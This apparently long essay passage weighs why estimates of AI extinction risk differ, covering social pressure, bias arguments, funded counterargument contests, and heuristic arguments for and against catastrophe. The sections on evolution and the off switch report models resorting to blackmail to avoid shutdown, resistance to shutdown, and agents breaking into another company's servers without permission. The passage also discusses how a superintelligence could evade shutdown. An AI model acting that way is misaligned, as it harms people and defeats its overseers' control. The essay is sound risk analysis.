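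The dismissals are therefore better evidence that sharing information with outsiders is risky for employees than that stating a high P(doom) is. That is still a serious problem, because outside evaluators depend on what employees tell them. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals that it cannot easily publish, but he expects people to speak less freely either way.

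### Sounding like science fiction

People may also keep quiet because talk of machines wiping out humanity sounds like a film plot. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote after resigning that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

Nate Soares made a similar complaint about people who work on AI policy. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

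Soares thinks people confuse their own discomfort at saying something unusual with evidence that it would be received badly. His main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened humanity with extinction. A friend who helped write the bill thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, since people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. He admits that the bill's failure did not favour either explanation, because each of them had interpreted it to fit what they already believed.

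He had more evidence from readers of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, as did most people who work in AI, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. (Soares was also asking his readers to order the book in advance.)

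Others in AI safety raised several objections:

- A more restrictive SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. Soares recalled having expected this himself, but thought that a bill about extinction would have improved the public debate.
- Politicians have become more receptive almost entirely because AI has become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers had done some of the work since.
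- Someone who puts the risk at 25% may honestly be unable to tell officials that development should simply stop, because a badly designed halt could make things worse.

The last objection is the strongest one against the claim that people understate their views, because an outsider cannot easily tell a timid speaker from an uncertain one. Soares's evidence from the book also mostly concerns whether plain speaking works, and he gives only a few cases of people hiding their views. The private praise from members of Congress is what one would expect if they feared for their reputations, but politicians also praise books out of politeness.

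The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a clearer case. Signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, it asks the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. It warns that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it, but does not mention extinction. Mowshowitz would have been more explicit, and in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* he counts the omission among the choices that let more people sign.

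The wording probably understates some signatories' beliefs and overstates those of others. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberately controlling the pace could do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

If worried experts soften their language, someone who judges expert opinion by speeches and open letters will think experts are less worried than they are. Surveys that do not publish names should be less affected.

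### Expecting good outcomes for oneself

Some people blame low estimates on a general human tendency to expect good outcomes for oneself. The best-known early evidence is psychologist Neil Weinstein's 1980 paper *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*. Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought themselves about 20% less likely to experience the bad events and about 15% more likely to experience the good ones. For a drinking problem, the average answer was 58% less likely. If the students had judged correctly, these differences should have averaged roughly zero.

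Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn disputed this in 2011, in a paper subtitled *A Cautionary Note*. They showed that realistic people can produce the same pattern if the bad event is rare and the answer scale is limited. Imagine that five students in 100 will have an early heart attack and that all 100 know who they are. Ninety-five correctly answer that their risk is 100% below average. The other five have 20 times the average risk, but Weinstein's scale stopped at five times the average, so the highest answer they can give is 400% above it. The group's average answer is then:

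(95 × −100% + 5 × 400%) / 100 = −75%

The group looks extremely optimistic even though every student was as accurate as the scale allowed. Other psychologists used a different test and found that people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad. Critics argued that this result could arise without bias, and the dispute has continued.

Even if the bias is real, it may not lower P(doom) much. Weinstein's students thought they would do better than their classmates, but in an extinction everyone would fare the same. The finding fits rivalry between companies more closely. Soares's example of honest speech is a developer who thinks nobody should race to build superintelligence but is doing it anyway, believing they can do it better "than the next guy". People at every leading company may believe this about themselves, in which case most of them are wrong.

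### Worried people inside the companies

These pressures have not made everyone at the companies optimistic. Five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also told her they feared executives would put profits before safety.

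OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if this hurts its own interests.

Employees who say their company's next product is not safe to sell are speaking against a large financial interest, so their testimony deserves some weight. But two dozen people are a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. A model could also be too dangerous to sell for reasons other than extinction risk, such as helping criminals break into banks, so doubts about releasing it are not estimates of the probability of extinction.

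The July petition gives a rough idea of how far concern has spread. When it had nearly 1,400 signatures, Wang guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading AI companies. That is a large share for a public statement about one's own industry, but it leaves about nine in ten who did not sign, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed, had never heard of the petition, or were afraid to sign.

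### How optimists answer

Many optimists say that they work with these systems every day and know them better than their critics do. Someone who spends the week correcting a model's mistakes may reasonably feel that an AI takeover is remote. They may also have seen many problems get fixed. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, whose 2019 interview Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite, put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%. One of his reasons was that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before failing in ways that could cause extinction, and that people would learn from the smaller failures.

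The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this. The failure fell far short of causing extinction, and outside investigators published a detailed report on it. However, Mills's sources say newer models have become harder to contain in internal tests, which suggests that the companies have not yet learned enough.

Daily experience with AI systems no longer clearly favours low estimates. The worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI also work with these systems every day, including models the public has not seen. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says that the company's more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He gives no figures, but if he is right, lack of familiarity does not explain their alarm.

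Optimists also say that researchers who call AI an ordinary technology get less publicity than those who warn of catastrophe. A warning that a product could end the world suggests that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. Such warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic's employees said in September that AI could kill everyone, and in November the company sold its shares above the price range it had first announced.

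This is a fair reply to the claim that money always pushes estimates down. It is strongest for academics who own no shares in AI companies and weaker for executives, who may lose some publicity but gain more if governments leave them alone. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected to the July petition on the day it attracted wide attention, saying that preaching doom and centralising control was more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist signed it, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), although both men have a stake in the company's success.

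### The two kinds of community compared

| | Concerned communities | Optimistic communities |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Workshops, online forums and personal conversations attract people open to the argument, and the unpersuaded drift away | Jobs attract people who think AI is safe enough to build, or that they will build it more safely than others; some of the worried resign |
| Money | Salaries and grants, mostly from a few donors who already think the risk is serious | Salaries, shares and investments that gain value if development continues; academics often have none of these |
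| Status | Members gain respect by taking the danger seriously and may feel that their work is historically important | Members gain respect by building capable systems and may lose it by sounding like science fiction |
| Supply of arguments | Full-time researchers have spent years developing the case for danger and answering objections | Fewer people work full-time on the case for safety, but companies and investors can pay for lobbying |
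| Cost of dissent | Disapproval from friends, being ignored, and possibly the loss of grants | Strained relations with colleagues, and possibly the loss of a job and of unvested shares |

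## The case for weighing the arguments and leaving motives aside

When a sceptic brings up the friendships and grants of AI safety researchers, others soon bring up the share options of AI company staff. People can trade these points indefinitely without learning whether advanced AI will be hard to control, so some participants would rather set motives aside and weigh the arguments.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

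The writer C. S. Lewis illustrated the point with a bank balance, in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints. Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying the man's psychology won't show whether he is right. Asking what led him astray makes sense only if the sum is wrong.

The *genetic fallacy* is judging a belief merely by where it came from. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against bans elsewhere. But the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, regardless of who found it first.

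Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why such attacks usually fail. Most bad ways of forming beliefs are haphazard. For example, a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. A critic who uses a belief's origin to argue that it is probably false would have to show that the process behind it produces mostly false beliefs, and neither side in the AI debate has shown this about the other.

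Klement also describes a case in which it is fair to criticize a belief's origin. If someone argues that a claim must be true because so many people believe it, a critic may reply that pressure to conform better explains the agreement. That reply removes one argument for the claim but doesn't affect the others. Evidence of social pressure therefore weakens an argument from agreement, such as "Hundreds of people who build AI think it could kill everyone." It has no bearing on whether a claim about technology is true, such as "Developers cannot reliably tell what an AI system is aiming at."

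Accusations of bias are also too easy to make. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that supporters of a moon colony may have watched too much science fiction, while its opponents may dislike technology. People tend to notice the biases that work against their own side and overlook the rest. They can also choose whether to dismiss the person closest to an issue as biased or trust them as an expert, since that person often has the most at stake and knows the most. Anthropic's engineers, for example, own shares in the company and have experience with its unreleased models.

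Alexander accepts an accusation of bias if the listener learns something new from it, if someone has measured the bias, or if a less biased source is available. An accusation based on the shareholdings of Anthropic's staff meets the first two conditions. Sempere's remark that people grow more worried after moving to the Bay Area fails the second, because he gave no figures. The third is hard to meet in this debate, since few people both know a lot about advanced AI and have nothing at stake.

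Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, sets a stricter standard for discounting someone's view. You need evidence that something biases them, and you must know of nothing that counteracts the bias. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, you think Kirsten clearly played better than Aksel at a school music contest, but the man beside you disagrees. You then learn that he is Aksel's father, which seems a good reason to discount his opinion. Ballantyne adds that the father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism, in which case you would no longer have that reason.

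Ballantyne thinks people can meet this standard less often than they would like. If they can't dismiss a well-informed opponent as biased, they may have to become less confident themselves. Leaving motives aside would therefore give someone who puts the risk at 90% and someone who puts it at 1% more reason to move toward each other's estimates.

### Bensinger's replies to Sempere

Rob Bensinger of MIRI took this approach to Sempere's essay. He first objected that selection affects every widely held claim. People probably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, for reasons unrelated to truth, but nobody concludes that they can't judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. The mere existence of a selection effect therefore proves little, but some selection effects, such as the argument filter, can be much larger than this one.

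His second reply was that arguments for risk would also outnumber arguments against it if the risk were real, because people would find good arguments and pass them on. He warned Sempere against becoming so suspicious that nobody with a high estimate could persuade him. Such a listener assumes that someone who offers mostly arguments for doom is hiding the arguments against it, and that someone who offers equal numbers of each can't really think doom is likely.

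Sempere answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding anything. Medieval scholars produced many proofs of God without conspiring, and he thought the problem could likewise lie in the community as a whole. He said experimental results, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still move him, but weak or fuzzy arguments would move him much less. This avoids the trap, but he and Bensinger still disagree about how fuzzy the arguments for AI risk are.

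Bensinger's third reply was that people have argued about AI risk for decades, with plenty of advocates on both sides. So a reader who worries about seeing a one-sided selection of arguments can spend a few more minutes looking up the counterarguments. Even if ten times as much effort had gone into finding reasons to worry, he thought the imbalance would matter far less when people were looking for the thousandth argument than when they were looking for the tenth.

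This is good advice as long as the important arguments are public. But Bensinger also wrote that not everyone should have an estimate as high as his, because not everyone has access to the same evidence. A reader who can't see some of that evidence has to decide how far to trust him, which makes his surroundings relevant again.

Finally, Bensinger argued that pessimism had not brought MIRI more money than optimism would have. MIRI began as an organisation for building advanced AI as quickly as possible, and Yudkowsky decided within its first few years that such AI would be dangerous. Its first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, had thought its members were technological optimists and stopped giving within a few years, when he found them too gloomy. Bensinger thought MIRI had understated its worries more often than it had exaggerated them.

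An organisation that changes its mind against its financial interest probably didn't do so for the money, so MIRI's change of mind is good evidence about how its alarm began. It is weaker evidence about people who joined later, many of whom came because they were already alarmed. Bensinger himself says that by 2023 the leaders and main funders of effective altruism were worried enough to give others social and financial reasons to look worried too. He thought the safest position to hold in the movement was a medium-sized probability, high enough to show that one took AI seriously but lower than MIRI's. If he is right, the pressure in that movement raises low estimates, such as 1%, and lowers high ones, such as 90%.

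Bensinger thought the most important selection effect was in machine learning, where it favours low estimates. The field is much larger than the AI safety community, and outsiders naturally treat its members as the experts.

### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Some people in AI safety think their colleagues rely far too much on one another's opinions and should work out for themselves how advanced AI would behave. They argue that deferring to others feels safe, because nobody gets blamed for a mistake everyone made, and that it tempts people to adopt the views of whoever has money or status.

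Deference also leads people to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a reader starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and hears ten researchers make the same claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the ten reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 1,024, and the reader's estimate should rise to 99%. If nine of them repeated what the tenth told them, only one ratio of 2 applies, and the estimate should rise to 18%.

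Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) gives a mathematical reason for preferring arguments to opinions. In its example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night. The pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery while the sprinkler runs, and is otherwise dry. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90%, whether or not it is night. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so a person who knows whether the sprinkler is running learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day.

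Yudkowsky argues that truth affects expert opinion in a similar way, through the arguments and evidence that experts see. For someone who knows the whole argument, the expert's opinion adds nothing:

P(claim | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim | argument)

If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent make equally good technical cases about rocks, and the references check out, a listener who understands both cases should trust them about equally. The listener can ignore motives for the same reason. Knowing an expert's motives helps a listener judge how much the expert's opinion is worth, but a listener who has checked the whole argument no longer needs the opinion.

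Boudry says that the origin of a belief is irrelevant only if you have a solid independent justification for it, as mathematicians do for the claim that there is no largest prime number. Few arguments about AI meet that condition. If a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he has delusions of persecution, you will rightly stop taking the claim seriously, because his word was all the evidence you had. The case for AI catastrophe is stronger than the friend's word but much weaker than a proof, so motives still matter to some extent.

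The arguments are difficult to weigh when some steps rest on judgment. Any reader can check Carlsmith's multiplication, but not, in the same way, the 40% probability he gave to safe AI being much harder to build. Yudkowsky concedes that judging a step may take intuitions that a listener could get only from the same thirty years of experience. Friends and colleagues could also have the most influence on intuitions of this kind.

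Many listeners can't check the technical steps either. *The Genetic Fallacy*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the example of people who can't evaluate the chess computer Deep Blue's moves. They trust the moves because they know how the program searches for good ones, and that is their only evidence that a move is good. Alexander goes further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* and argues that people who would fall for too many bad arguments are wise to resist even the arguments they can't answer. He had never heard a coherent argument against the idea that we live in a computer simulation, but he had also never met anyone who fully accepted the idea. People who are easily persuaded by bad arguments would do badly if they followed every argument about AI that they couldn't refute.

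Even an expert can't check an argument against objections that nobody has written down. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives the example of *fast take-off*, the idea that AI would go very quickly from modest abilities to far beyond human ones. In the early 2000s, the case for it had significant gaps because its supporters had not addressed many possible arguments for a slow take-off. When others later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to that view. A careful reader in 2005 could have found every published step plausible and still have been too confident in a fast take-off.

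Some of the missing arguments may support higher estimates of risk. The most convincing way to show that dangerous AI is easy to build would be to explain how, but a responsible person who knew how would keep quiet.

Listeners have motives too. Klement notes that a mathematician should trust a newly finished proof less after working under great stress or pressure to publish. Likewise, someone who checks an argument about AI among friends who already accept it, or in an office where everyone owns shares, should trust their own judgment of it less. Alexander thinks people's own biases are the ones most worth looking for. He suspects that unpleasant encounters with communists have biased him against communism, so he reads communist books in search of good arguments.

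### Paying for counterarguments

Looking up the other side's arguments helps only if someone has developed them. Bensinger thought more effort might have gone into arguments against AI risk than into arguments for it, but he called that effort shallower. People who want to win an office debate or write a newspaper column look for a different kind of argument than people who work on the question full-time. If a thousand people each spend an afternoon on the question, they may all come up with the same few objections.

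In the discussion under *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a reader named Raemon describes becoming more worried about AI over four years, partly from reading critics who seemed not to understand the main points. But critics who are new to a subject often write poor replies even when they are right, so a poor reply is only weak evidence that the critic is wrong. Raemon has since found critics who address most of the real points, but none who showed that AI is not extremely risky.

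In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes for changing its mind about AI. It had heard people say that experts could easily explain what was wrong with its views but couldn't be bothered, and wanted to find out whether this was true. The largest prizes depended on how much an entry changed the fund's probability estimates. The fund defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could cheaply do any job a human can.

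| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund acknowledged that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit a mistake. It therefore planned a separate panel of superforecasters who could award prizes that the fund had wrongly withheld.

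Readers still objected that three months gave experts with other jobs little time to enter. They also objected that someone with evidence on both sides had a reason to submit only the evidence that pushed the estimate toward a threshold, so a contest meant to counter one-sided evidence could reward it. One reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already published critical reviews of its reports on AI, apparently without changing the minds of those who relied on the reports. For example, the economist Dietrich Vollrath had put the chance of AI causing explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Others replied that the reviewers had also praised the reports, and that some of the reviewers' objections were little more than intuitions.

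FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the contest, wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. By then the contest had drawn some serious criticism of the case for AI risk. Entries listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page include *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, and an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI won't take over the world by out-planning everyone.

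Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest, partly so that this work would not be wasted. Commenting on Schukraft's *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022), one entrant to the first contest said they would almost certainly not have written their entry without a financial incentive. Another reader asked for judges from outside effective altruism, to test whether the movement had become an echo chamber.

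Six of the new contest's 135 submissions won prizes totaling $225,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One winning entry argued that financial market prices did not reflect an expectation of transformative AI within 30 years. Another put the chance of *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1% by default. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had estimated a far lower risk of extinction from AI than AI experts had. Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

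Open Philanthropy paid for counterarguments, but Schukraft told readers that the winning entries had not moved its judges very much. Schukraft also said that the winners were sceptical because the contest had asked for challenges. The arguments may not have been strong enough, or the judges may have been too attached to their existing views. A verdict from the Future Fund's superforecaster panel might have helped to show which, but the fund collapsed before the panel could give one.

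A one-off prize is also a poor substitute for years of salaried work. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years to the Forecasting Research Institute, about 20 times what it later spent on the prizes. But that money was for measuring opinion and testing forecasts, not developing the sceptical case.

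## How far quick general arguments about AI can be trusted

Someone who sets motives aside still has to judge the arguments, and most people first hear the quick, heuristic ones.

Optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree mostly about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down 209 conclusions about existential risk that guests had reached on the Lex Fridman podcast, then looked for the premises on which the two sides first disagreed. About 40% of these disagreements concerned what causes what, and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned present facts, and only 11% concerned values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and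 whether people could recover from a serious failure. The percentages are rough because they come from one podcast and language models did the sorting.

### A smarter species

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the argument from species in four steps. Humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better. A species with greater abilities would dominate humans in the same way. AI will in effect be such a species, so it will dominate humans.

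The argument is right that humans owe their position to their abilities, and nothing guarantees they will keep it. But AI Impacts also lists objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them. Powerful countries rarely wipe out weaker ones today, and most colonies eventually became independent. Human dominance may also come less from individual brains than from culture, which lets people store knowledge and pass it on.

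These objections vary in strength. The history of colonies is not very reassuring, because some colonized peoples lost most of their population and land. If culture is what matters, language models start with a lot of it, since they learn from human writing.

The comparison also treats ability as a single quantity, but AI's abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in 2026, but expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues. Unlike a rival species, AI systems still depend on people for chips and electricity.

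### What evolution got wrong

Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people invented contraception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this to argue that training an AI to behave well may not make it want what its developers want. If developers train an AI to paint a barn red, it might instead want bright colours or approving looks, and it would stop painting barns once it found a better way to get those.

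Evolution shows that selecting for one goal can produce minds with other goals, but one case doesn't show that this usually happens. Natural selection had no foresight and never checked what people wanted, whereas developers can test a model in many situations and change its training when they see a problem. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a written exchange with Carlsmith, Soares raised the idea that natural selection might have made people care about spreading their genes if it had watched for other goals and designed environments to correct them. Carlsmith thought something like this could be true, so he did not count evolution as especially strong evidence about developers who are trying to avoid the problem.

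Experiments on real models are better evidence than the analogy. In 2025, Anthropic reported that leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown in invented scenarios. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied similar resistance and concluded that the models were confused about which instructions to follow. The models allowed shutdown when plainly told to. The resistance disappeared easily, which gives sceptics some support, but no developer had intended it, and the argument from evolution predicts unintended behaviour of this kind.

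### From unlimited ability to the next model

Another argument starts with a system of unlimited ability. Such a system could outwit its operators and invent weapons nobody understands, so it would be extremely dangerous unless it had the right goals. AI is becoming more capable, so the systems companies are about to build will be extremely dangerous too.

The claim about unlimited ability is hard to dispute, but the conclusion about coming systems doesn't follow from it. Let f(c) be the chance that a system of ability c could defeat every human defence if it tried. Even if f(c) approaches 1 as c grows without limit, that doesn't determine its value for any particular system, and for next year's models it could be 0.9 or 0.0001.

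MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) tries to fill this gap. It lists several advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that any one of them could be enough for AI to quickly outperform humans in science and engineering. Bensinger likes the example of the game of Go, in which humans stopped beating the best programs within about a year of a program first beating a professional. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed 2,500 years of human play after practicing against itself for about 72 hours.

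But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise it millions of times on a computer. Nobody can rehearse a world takeover that way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that danger from an AI acting on its own also depends on its freedom to act, its access to outside systems and the weakness of the safeguards around it. They add that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not support the whole path. Carlsmith told Soares that stories of AI takeover become harder to tell without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking. Soares thought those abilities, along with manipulating human minds and exploiting unknown physics, were easily enough for a takeover.

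Katja Grace of AI Impacts suspects, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. If companies have some reason to build AI systems that pursue goals, people assume extremely goal-driven systems will appear almost at once. If AI can help improve AI, they assume the feedback will be explosive. If a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they call it worthless. Grace calls this a weak guess and says it may well be unfair.

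Her analysis of the race to build AI shows why the size of a force matters. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if anyone builds, there is a chance p that everything is destroyed and both players lose 10 units. If the other player holds back, building is worth on average:

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 10 − 1 = 9 − 20p

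If the other player holds back, holding back is worth 0, and building is better only if p, the risk of extinction, is below 45%. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building is better only if p is below 90%. Both players should therefore build regardless when the risk is below 45%, and neither should when it is above 90%. Between those thresholds, as in the 50% case Grace works through, each player should do whatever the other does. Grace made the numbers up. Extinction would really be far worse than losing ten times a research budget, which would bring the first threshold far below 45%. The second would stay at 90%, because a player who holds back while the other builds faces the same risk of extinction as one who joins in. A high enough risk therefore outweighs the incentive to race, but how high it must be depends on what the other player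 does.

### More ways to fail than to work

*The lethal reality hypothesis* argues that complex systems, including civilisation, have far more ways to fail than to keep working. For example, only a few of the possible arrangements of a watch's parts tell the time.

One reply is that mosquitoes are also complex systems but are very hard to wipe out. They breed and adapt, and people also repair damage. The number of fatal states would determine the risk only if the world moved between states at random. The original argument is stronger for dangers that allow no second attempt, because people cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone.

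The same rule of thumb can also give reasons for hope. Grace uses it to argue that even ignorant regulation would slow AI down, since disrupting something takes much less understanding than making it work. An AI's plan to take over the world could also go wrong in many ways.

A list of routes to disaster is more useful than a count of fatal states. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could kill everyone by who intends it: a government, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Critch and Tsimerman are right that humanity has to avoid all five. How worrying this is depends on the probabilities, since five routes with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to only five in a million.

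The Hugging Face break-in was one such failure, and it did not spread into a wider disaster. That is some evidence that a single failure need not cause everything else to fail, though the systems that failed were much weaker than those that people concerned about existential risk have in mind.

### Failed predictions of doom

Sceptics can point to a long record of failed doomsday predictions. The record shows how easily people come up with extinction stories that sound plausible and are hard to refute, so a plausible story about AI should not be enough to convince anyone.

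But the record is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. The list would contain only failures however great the past dangers had been. People have also correctly foreseen smaller disasters, such as the collapse of major fisheries. Most current forecasts about AI have not yet reached their end dates. Hubinger's, for example, runs until 2036.

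Some predictions failed because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing the date problem that could have crashed computers in 2000, and little went wrong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explains that a forecast can change the risk it describes. Suppose governments will act only if the published risk is above 20%, and that action would reduce the true risk from 30% to 5%. Any published figure above 20% would then be too high, because governments would act, and any other figure would be too low, because they would not. Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving two conditional figures, 30% without action and 5% with it.

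### A world that changes slowly

New technology often takes decades to change everyday life. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, despite enormous economic and human reasons to hurry. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

Drawing on the history of technology, LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier inventions. If AI systems try to manipulate people, for instance, each person's own AI assistant could block the attempts the way a spam filter blocks spam.

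This is a good reason to doubt that a new model will transform hospitals or governments within months. It is a weaker reason to expect AI's abilities to grow slowly. Even superforecasters have badly underestimated recent progress, and as Kapoor and colleagues argue, technical progress can be rapid while organisations change slowly. A dangerous system might not have to wait for organisations to adopt it, though. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face's servers without permission. Countermeasures also usually come after a first attack, so the history LeCun cites is of little use if the first attack is fatal.

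### Seeing the danger in time

The researcher Stefan Schubert uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a danger they can see. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution. Schubert thinks there is an element of this bias in the AI debate. Extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. Many people also confuse a prediction of what will happen with a warning of what will happen if nobody acts.

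Sleepwalk bias is a reason to lower a risk estimate that leaves out how people would react to the danger, but it doesn't show how far to lower it. People sometimes ignore clear warnings. Optimism about the response can also weaken it, because people who trust others to act may do nothing themselves.

Grace gives many examples of valuable technologies that caution has slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Countries with very different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions, even without a formal agreement.

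Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about which disasters AI most resembles. Soares described Covid-19 as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would still not stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought the world would respond forcefully if an AI killed 50 million people before someone stopped it. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought such a warning was unlikely because few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

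The response in 2026 has been mixed. The July petition and OpenAI's new safety requirements show that people have noticed the danger. But OpenAI also fired METR's main technical contact, and people may still not respond adequately to the danger they have noticed.

### The off switch

In 2016, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and respond by turning off the computers. By 2023, he considered AI an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat his 2016 question as part of a broader argument that humanity will have several chances to intervene. According to this argument, people could decide not to build a superintelligent AI, keep control of the resources it needs, deny it access to weapons, or shut it down.

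Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances would help much, because a superintelligence could copy itself to other computers, prepare for an attempted shutdown, or become so important to power grids and banks that turning it off would cause chaos. This argument is persuasive for a system that by definition greatly exceeds people at almost everything. But it is a version of the argument from unlimited ability, and it applies less to the weaker systems that will come first.

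An off switch is useful for those systems if people notice the problem and are willing to act. The DeepMind result suggests that current models can accept shutdown when their instructions are clear, but the break-in shows that agents can do damage outside the environment their operators intended. As companies come to depend on AI, switching it off will also cost them more.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in not building a dangerous system. That requires companies to recognise the danger beforehand and hold back together. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause, but no leading AI company joined it.

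### Necessary steps and separate routes

The layout of the case for catastrophe can change an estimate as much as the evidence does. Suppose catastrophe requires five steps, and each is 70% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all five is:

0.7⁵ = 17%

Now suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. The probability that at least one leads there is:

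1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Someone who thinks every step is likely therefore ends up less worried than someone who thinks every route is unlikely.

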